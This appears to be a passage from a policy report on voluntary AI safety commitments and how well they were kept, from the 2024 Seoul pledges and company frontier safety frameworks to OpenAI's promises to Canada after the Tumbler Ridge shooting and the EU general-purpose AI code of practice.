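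The hosts had reason to want firmer commitments than those made at Bletchley. In late April, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed there to pre-release testing had yet to give the British institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

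### What the companies promised

A signatory must first assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must then set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. Next, it must describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. Finally, it must set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway, which in the extreme case means not developing or deploying the model.

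Suppose a company decides that none of its models may give a novice effective help with making a nerve agent. Its tests then show that a new model can give such help. The company trains the model to refuse, adds a filter and tests again. It has promised to stop if people can still get the information and nothing else it tries works.

The company makes every judgement in this sequence. It chooses the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk is below that threshold. It may also keep details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text names nobody to do this. The commitments stay on level 3 of the five-level scale because they have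 a date but no outside check.

Two other provisions matter for what happened later. "Frontier AI" covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that is a year behind has little to assess. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons.

Supporters mostly praised the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe. Yoshua Bengio welcomed it and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic laws. Companies also signed a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May, which opens with something much easier to agree to, their role in fostering the AI industry and supporting social progress.

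### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that Britain added organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February, a few days before the summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, includes four signatories that were not among the first 16: the American companies Magic and Nvidia, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

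An early version of that list, from around the time of the deadline, has 11 published frameworks from the 20 signatories. One of them, xAI's, was a draft. Nvidia had published by March, which made twelve, and then the count stopped rising. This was the position at the end of 2025:

| Position | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
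| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had not published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI without specifically addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories had clearly kept the easiest part of the pledge, which required only a document. Those ten included only one of the two Gulf signatories and none of the three Chinese ones.

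There is no full count for late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework. The institute's table from the previous November, Future of Life Institute (2025), had listed Z.ai's framework as published. Parts of that table rely on companies' own reports, which may explain the error. METR's list matches the later finding.

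The deadline probably sped things up. When METR compared company policies in August 2024, it had three to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later, METR (2025) reported nine more. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, but nine companies from five countries are unlikely to have done so in the same few months without a common date. The deadline could not compel a company that was prepared to miss it, because the only consequence was a mention on METR's list.

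A company could also publish something without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported nine days after the Paris summit began that most of the 16 had not met every part of it. The group named Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had not.

### Paris and New Delhi

The frameworks were due at the AI Action Summit, which France co-chaired with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The agenda included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and safety was only one part of the theme on trust. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain was one of the two governments that had collected the companies' pledges in Seoul.

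Ministers in Seoul also wanted to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, Freshfields noted. Shared thresholds would have dealt with the largest gap in the commitments, which was that each company could decide for itself what was intolerable. The frameworks that companies later published still used their own thresholds.

India hosted the next summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was larger again, with a public exhibition beside the official meetings, and focused on access to AI and its use in development. Developers made new voluntary commitments there to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. These aims are useful, particularly for countries whose languages the big developers neglect, but neither would require a company to hold back a model.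 Switzerland offered to host the following summit in Geneva in 2027.

France and India chose broader subjects for their summits, and by 2025 the American government no longer wanted to organise these meetings around safety. Those choices explain the drift better than the size of the later summits does. Seoul also brought together governments, companies and civil society, and the companies had agreed the text before it opened. A host could have prepared a stricter pledge for Paris in the same way. The change of focus left nobody in government with the job of reading the frameworks, so outside groups took it on.

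### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reading of the twelve published frameworks. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. One researcher scored the first three groups and another the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

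Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies already had examples to follow for much of what they lacked. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could have adopted risk committees and internal audits from banking.

These figures score companies against what Stelling and colleagues describe as an aspirational benchmark, not against the Seoul pledge. Quoting them as a measure of compliance with the pledge is unfair to the companies, because a company can do everything it promised in Seoul and still lose points for having no executive risk officer, which the commitments do not require.

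Some of the criteria do come close to the Seoul wording, though, and the companies scored poorly on those. They had promised thresholds for intolerable risk, but all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could check. The few that gave numbers differed widely. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm was much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

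Neither company gave a probability, and without one the number of deaths is a poor guide to what is tolerable. A model with a 1% chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people has the same expected toll, ten deaths a year, as a model with a 10% chance per year of contributing to one that kills 100. A company that names only the size of the disaster has not said whether it would release one of these models, both or neither. Estimating such probabilities for AI is very hard, and a made-up figure would be worse than none. But the companies could at least have described the evidence that would make them stop.

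Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the highest score for commitments to stop, at 50%. The other eight companies got 25% or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise would not cover a model that only matched a dangerous rival. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a more favourable picture, listing conditions for halting among the things the policies have in common. Both descriptions are accurate, because the clauses exist but most of them leave the company free to continue.

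Measures against loss of control were weaker still, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Google DeepMind, for instance, was "actively researching approaches" to models that reach its highest level for misalignment. This is honest, since nobody has a proven method. But if the safeguards do not exist yet, a company can only offer to stop, so the promise to stop matters more for loss of control than for other risks.

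The study has limits. The boundary between a 25% and a 50% answer is a matter of judgement, although the researchers published their reasoning for every score. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers also read only documents, so xAI scored 75% for its promises to disclose risks even though it released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. The Future of Life Institute's table of November 2025 lists xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's survey answers.

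The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, covers more than documents. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The four companies without a framework got a D- or an F. Reviewers complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can override the company's safety advisory group.

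The two studies agree on the top two companies and on most of the faults, but this is limited confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part of the index. The reviewers chose their own grades and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a C- reflects general agreement or an average of a B and an F.

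Stelling and colleagues also noticed that two companies made their frameworks vaguer during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, but its next version changed this to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. Neither company clearly justified the changes. The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach but require it to publish its reasons, so these edits come closer to a clear breach than most of the low scores do.

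### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic did explain itself, but its case is harder to judge. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The May 2025 version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, it would pause the training of more capable models. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute describes the replacement as "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

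Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. The May 2025 version already contained a milder form of this argument, so the earlier promise was not absolute. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from its own model would then be small.

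If Anthropic trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the model's safeguards failed, and a rival was a month behind, the revised policy would allow the company to deploy the model. The Seoul commitments would not, because they contain no exception for competition.

Anthropic has two possible defences. The first is the clause that lets approaches evolve, which covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments, including the fourth, which contains the promise to halt. Anthropic published extensive reasons, as the clause requires, and Stelling and colleagues compare it favourably with xAI and Google DeepMind on this point. The second defence is a footnote that lets companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors". A company could count its rivals' behaviour among those factors, and then a model that added little to the existing danger would never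 cross the threshold.

Neither defence is very convincing. Governments announced the promise to halt as the core of the agreement, and the freedom to change methods is an odd reason to drop the result those methods were supposed to secure. If a company may redefine "intolerable" whenever a competitor catches up, the threshold no longer limits anything. Still, the drafters wrote the clause broadly and gave nobody the authority to interpret it, so nobody can rule on whether Anthropic broke the promise it made in Seoul. METR's *Published company policies* shows at least four later versions of the policy, up to 3.4.

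The Future of Life Institute found that, like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause, in some cases with conditions about competitors. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues explain that this could happen when companies measure their risk against that of their rivals, because a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is concerned instead that fixed thresholds put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict.

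Both worries are about stopping alone, and the Seoul commitments looked like a partial answer. Companies from several countries, including China, had promised to stop under similar conditions, so in theory none of them had to fear being the only one. In practice no company could check whether another had reached a threshold, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, on condition that well-resourced developers in several countries stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The Seoul text had no provision for verification, and it is reasonable for a company to want that before stopping. But no company can provide it alone, so the two endorsements commit Anthropic and OpenAI to little.

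The frameworks have acquired some legal force. California now requires large developers to publish them and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Stelling and colleagues also mention the EU's code of practice, whose signatories must supply frameworks to European officials. This legal force may be the most durable result of Seoul, if the pledge helped make such documents normal enough for legislators to demand them. California's law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

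## Meetings about a single present harm, 2024 to 2026

The companies that signed in Seoul had to set thresholds for disasters that had not yet happened. Between 2024 and 2026, developers also made promises about harms that had already occurred: political deepfakes, nonconsensual sexual images, and a mass shooting by someone OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT. A narrow subject should make it easier to write a promise that outsiders can check. OpenAI's 2026 promises to Canada fit this expectation fairly well, the commitments on sexual images only partly, and the election accord hardly at all.

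### The election accord announced in Munich

More than 50 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024, and AI fakes were already circulating. In January, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice tried to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary (O'Brien and Swenson, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024). The Bletchley summit in November 2023 had produced no promise to label political deepfakes. On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political leaders and military and intelligence officials.

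Companies led this accord and governments endorsed it. The large platforms "helped broker" the agreement, according to O'Brien and Swenson, and executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced it. The text does not name its drafters, but it is written on the companies' behalf throughout, and no government is a party to it. In a launch statement from the Munich Security Conference (2024), the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said the companies' step was "in the right direction". Věra Jourová of the European Commission supported their voluntary actions but said the Commission would insist on full compliance with the law. The accord alone would probably not meet the condition that a government host or sponsor the talks, but it is a useful comparison because it shows what companies promised about a single harm when they set the terms themselves.

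The other signatories included Anthropic, Inflection, Stability AI, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, the chip designer Arm and Elon Musk's X. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign. The number of signatories later rose to 27.

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate, an election official or another key figure, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It leaves out written text, research models and tools meant mainly for businesses.

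The eight commitments are much looser. Signatories agreed to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content, assess their models for election risks, and share tools and warnings with one another. They also agreed to tell the public what they were doing, consult civil society and support public education. On their own platforms, they committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive election content and "seeking to appropriately address" it, but did not promise to ban or remove it. Nick Clegg of Meta said the accord was not meant to put every company in a "straitjacket".

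If a platform found a cloned recording the night before a vote in which a candidate announces that she has withdrawn, it could delete the recording, label it, or leave it up and point to a published policy on such recordings. Any of these could count as an appropriate response under the accord. The commitments run "through 2024" but set no deadline for any particular step. The firmest of them reach level 3 on the five-level scale, and several are principles.

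One promise was that signatories were "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI-generated content. An outsider could test this simply by making 100 realistic pictures with a company's public image generator, downloading them and running them through software that reads this information. If the software finds none in December, the company has not delivered what it was working toward, but it has not clearly broken its promise, because it can reply that the work continues.

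A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) provided the most detailed check on whether signatories had kept their commitments. It used three occasions on which they could report what they had done. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had written to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website, and only 12 of 27 answered the Brennan Center in December. On average, the responses covered about two thirds of the eight commitments.

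The answers also varied in quality. Google pointed to a contribution of €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as proof that it was helping other companies, but gave no example.

The Brennan Center accepted what companies reported without verifying it and used each company's best answer from the three occasions, so companies that reported a lot got generous ratings. Companies that did not report have less excuse here than under the White House commitments, because the signatories had promised to be transparent about this work.

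The Brennan Center also found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. In *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, Frazier (2025) gave AI labs and public policies some of the credit. They may deserve it, but the outcome would look the same if deepfakes changed few votes. The accord's effect is also hard to separate from what companies were already doing. Microsoft and Meta had announced election measures the previous November, and the launch statement described the accord as building on the companies' "ongoing work". A company that already had a policy on election content could sign without changing much. The US communications regulator had also recently confirmed that automated calls with AI-generated voices were illegal, although this did not cover the same recordings on social media.

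### Sexual images: promises divided among companies

The US government played a larger part in the commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which covers intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent and sexual images of children. In May 2024 the White House (2024) called on companies to limit websites and apps whose main business is such abuse, and on Congress to strengthen legal protections. On 12 September it announced voluntary commitments. AccessWDUN's *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery by curbing nudity* (2024), an Associated Press report, described them as a deal "brokered by the Biden administration". The announcement does not mention a meeting, so the public knows even less about these negotiations than about those of 2023.

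The September announcement by the White House (2024) contains three promises about developing AI models:

| Promise | Companies |
|---|---|
| Source datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Use feedback and repeated stress tests during development to stop models producing such images | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |
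| Remove nude images from training datasets, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Common Crawl collects data from the open internet, which developers use to train models. It accepted only the promise about sourcing data.

Other companies announced measures specific to their own businesses. The payment services Cash App and Square were curbing payments to firms that produce or publish abusive images. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing software, had banned tools designed to make fake intimate images. Microsoft was also running a pilot to find copies of images that survivors had reported and remove them from Bing's search results. Snap promised to strengthen its reporting process. The announcement lists only measures of this kind for Google and Meta, such as changes to Google's search engine, and neither company joined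 the three promises about models.

Wang and colleagues saw some of their advice reflected in the 2024 text but did not say which parts. The division of tasks is the clearest match, since a payment company now handled payments. The wording is also more precise than in 2023, because "removing nude images" describes a specific act. But no company had to report by a set date whether it had removed anything, so the three promises stay at level 3. Wang and colleagues commented on the design of these commitments and did not check whether the companies kept them.

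Checking the promise of "removing nude images from AI training datasets" would require access to the data, which the commitments don't give to any outsider. An auditor with access could draw 10,000 images at random. If none is a nude image, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 3 in 10,000. In a dataset of one billion images, that would still allow for up to 300,000 nude images, so the auditor would want a larger sample or automated detection as well. Asking the finished model for a nude image is a poor substitute for inspecting the data, because a filter on the model's output can block the image even if the company never cleaned the training data.

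The words "when appropriate" have a defensible purpose, since a model that helps doctors examine skin, for example, may need pictures of naked bodies. But each company decides when the exception applies. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that voluntary commitments can let companies choose the standards by which others judge them (The 19th, 2024).

Some signatories also gave up very little by making the promises. Anthropic had no image generator, so a promise not to generate abusive pictures hardly restricted its business. Stability AI and Midjourney, which did make image generators, were not among the companies that accepted the three promises, and neither were the makers of "nudify" apps. Existing law is another reason to be careful about crediting the White House, because sexual images of children were already illegal and every developer therefore had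 a reason to keep them out of its data. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came later and does not regulate training data.

### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. The Wall Street Journal later revealed that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages that mentioned gun violence. Employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police but decided against it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*.

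OpenAI had not broken an obvious rule. Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but does not require them to (Global News, *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). The company had therefore set its own threshold for contacting the police (evidence of credible and imminent planning), and its reviewers concluded that the account did not meet it.

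Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa to explain its safety protocols and its threshold for passing on threats (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). On 24 February Solomon and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture met senior OpenAI staff. The ministers had expected concrete solutions but got none, though the company agreed to return with proposals. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the next day that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly, the government is going to be making changes" (Castanet, *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*).

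The proposals arrived two days after the meeting in a letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. The most important change in the letter was that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before being referred, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Someone who wrote for weeks about shooting classmates without naming a school or a day might have stayed below the old threshold but could be referred under the new one. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 if it were discovered at the time of the letter.

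However, the letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so the ministers apparently did not cause this change. One reason for it may have been the lawsuits OpenAI already faced in the United States, which claimed that ChatGPT had driven young people to self-harm and suicide. OpenAI denied the claims. The meeting more clearly influenced a smaller promise, to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which OpenAI made per "the request of the Ministers". Few documents from closed meetings link a government's request to a company's promise so explicitly.

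Solomon replied that the letter lacked a detailed plan and arranged to speak to Altman, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* (2026). They met by video on 4 March. The table compares the letter with what Solomon announced afterwards, as reported in Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

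| Subject | Letter of 26 February | Solomon's statement of 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| Police contact | Direct points of contact with Canadian police | A direct contact with the national police force, the RCMP |
| Earlier cases | The account from June 2025 would now go to the police | A review of previously flagged cases, with missed ones going to the RCMP |
| Banned users who return | Better detection | A report on the new systems for identifying them and other high-risk users |
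| Canadian experts | Work with them on the referral criteria | An assessment of how to include them in reviewing cases |
| Users in distress | Referral to local helplines | Referral to local services |

The second meeting added the report and the review of earlier cases. Solomon also said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine OpenAI's model. That would provide an outside check on the promises, but neither the letter nor the reported statement sets a date for finishing the work, so the promises remain on level 3.

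According to CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Solomon said publicly that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office. Solomon's written statement mentions only the assessment in the table. Altman may have offered more in conversation than Solomon's office wrote down, but only the written version gives Canada something definite to hold him to.

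The review of earlier cases is the easiest promise to check. OpenAI promised to ensure that missed cases "are promptly reported to the RCMP". A journalist or member of parliament could ask the RCMP how many of these cases it had received since 4 March, without asking for names. If the answer were zero, OpenAI would have to explain whether it had found no missed cases or had not looked. Its claim about the June 2025 account is harder to test. An outside panel would need the messages and have to judge them alongside similar conversations from harmless users, without knowing which user became an attacker.

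Such a panel would also show how many more false alarms a lower threshold would produce. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts in a year and ten of the users later attack someone. A high threshold that refers 100 accounts to the police might catch three of the ten. A lower one that refers 2,000 might catch eight, but the police would also receive the private conversations of 1,992 people who would never have attacked anyone. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that rushing to mandatory disclosure carried significant risks and that people would not want Google to monitor their emails in this way. The ministers' meetings with OpenAI did not settle how many false alarms are acceptable.

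By 10 April the AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). This was the most useful result of the meetings, because people outside the company could now read the rules that its reviewers apply. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have warned the police, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Families of victims had already sued in California. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was legally responsible.

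The federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June. It would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly and to have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. A parliamentary committee was still studying it on 19 November (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital*, 2026). The meetings deserve limited credit for the bill, since the culture minister, Marc Miller, had said before the first one that online safety legislation was in preparation and that he would not tie it to the shooting. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) describes duties to interrupt some crisis conversations and direct users to human help, and to publish safety plans supervised by a new regulator. It lists no duty to alert the police. If the final law doesn't include one, OpenAI will still decide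 when to call the police.

### One harm or one company

These texts all concern a single harm but differ greatly in precision. The number of companies that had to accept the same wording explains the difference better than the subject does. The Munich accord had to suit a chip designer, several social networks and the makers of chatbots, so it offered them a choice of measures. The White House divided its list among companies, so it could be more specific. OpenAI negotiated alone, so Canada could ask about one banned account and one missing telephone contact, and OpenAI could not cite an industry average in its defence.

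A promise by one company protects people only from that company's mistakes. A user banned by OpenAI can move to a competitor with a higher threshold for calling the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, therefore wanted a national standard and called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort for the people in Tumbler Ridge".

The meetings also differed in ways other than the number of companies. OpenAI faced ministers two weeks after a massacre, with families grieving and a justice minister threatening to legislate. Public anger that strong might have produced the same letter after a public hearing or a meeting with five companies. Canada's permissive privacy law also mattered, because it let OpenAI refer more cases to police without waiting for parliament. Some of the remedies were cheap, since a police contact costs almost nothing and OpenAI had already paid for the new referral criteria.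 The review of old cases was riskier, because every missed case it uncovered could embarrass the company and perhaps lead to another lawsuit.

Solomon planned to meet other AI companies in the weeks after the shooting. Their answers would help distinguish between these explanations, because they dealt with the same minister under the same privacy law, but none of them had banned the attacker and then kept quiet about it. If they agreed to a review of their own old cases, then a company probably did not need to be directly blamed for a tragedy before it would accept one.

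## The European Union's code of practice, 2024 to 2026: negotiation with a law behind it

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Talks that began that autumn produced a code of practice on how to meet those duties. A company could argue for an easier test during the talks, but it would still have a duty to test if it walked out. OpenAI, by contrast, could have turned down every request from Canada's ministers, because no Canadian law obliged it to agree.

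Every supplier of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for certain large-scale harms. These duties were already law during the talks but did not take effect until 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the final code appeared. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for another year.

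### Thirteen experts and nearly 1,000 participants

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the talks but left the drafting to 13 independent experts. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright, and three on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report agreed at Bletchley, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The AI Office required the experts to have no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

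Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening session on 30 September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they included developers, firms that build on other companies' models, rights holders, academics and civil society groups. The experts published drafts in November, December and March. After each one, participants could speak in the working groups or comment in writing. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The final text was due by 1 May 2025 but came out on 10 July.

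Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. It followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised "high-level meeting minutes" only to registered participants in the wider process, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024).

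The public could therefore read each draft but not what a particular company had said about it. The last round was the hardest to follow, because the experts published no draft between March and July.

### Outside testing and discrimination

Two provisions show how the text moved. The first concerns outside checks for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and the second concerns discrimination.

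| Version | Outside checks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A separate measure on assessments by independent experts | One of the named systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A commitment limited to risks the company has identified | On a secondary list "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Outside tests of the model, with two exemptions | A risk to consider, but not one of the four named risks |

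The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes a measure for outside checks of both the risks and the company's safeguards against them. The final provision, in an appendix to the Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is narrower and covers evaluations of the model. An evaluator can report that a model gives good advice on growing a virus without having any say in whether the company's safeguards are good enough for release.

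A company may skip the outside evaluation if, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account. The first exemption avoids repeating tests on a slightly altered model. The second is more worrying, since few people can test whether a model can help with nerve agents, and the shortage is likely to be worst for the most dangerous subjects. Even with these exemptions, the requirement is firmer than the Seoul pledge, which named nobody to check a company's thresholds.

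The change on discrimination drew more protest. The digital rights group CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that its preamble mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. Yet the third draft named none of these among the risks that every developer of an advanced model had to assess. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups objected that the code now mentioned fundamental rights only for information. They also noted that outside assessors would look only at risks the company had identified, so a company that didn't list discrimination would face no outside check on it.

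The letter cited a news report that EU legislators had raised "great concern" about the code. The final text partly addressed the critics' concerns. When a company looks for systemic risks, it must now consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and privacy, but it still decides whether any of them is serious enough to count as systemic. The four risks a company must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

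There is still no record of who asked for the original downgrade. Developers had an interest in a shorter list, but the experts may have had their own reasons. One possible reason is that the chapter covers models, not the products built on them, and discrimination often depends on the product. A recruitment tool, for instance, falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. That argument is weaker now that the EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act's main safeguards against a biased recruitment tool will not apply, though ordinary discrimination law does.

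### The dispute over the workshops

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that the workshops gave large developers a structural advantage over everyone else. The European Commission had explained in its July 2024 call for participants, before the talks began, that it was inviting providers to workshops in addition to the general sessions because they are the "main addressees" of the code. The other participants would get minutes of the workshops.

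There is a practical case for meeting the companies privately. The people who would have to run the tests know what they cost and which ones are impossible, and they might not discuss their security in front of hundreds of strangers. The companies also did not write the code, unlike in Munich, where they appear to have written the text.

But providers had much more access to the chairs than other participants did. If 1,000 participants split evenly into four working groups, each person would have about 43 seconds to speak in a three-hour meeting. At the November meetings, participants could give spoken feedback, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions through online polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Providers could do all this and then talk to the chairs directly in their own workshops.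 In January and March 2025, these workshops were scheduled for a week after the working group meetings, so providers could respond to what critics had said there.

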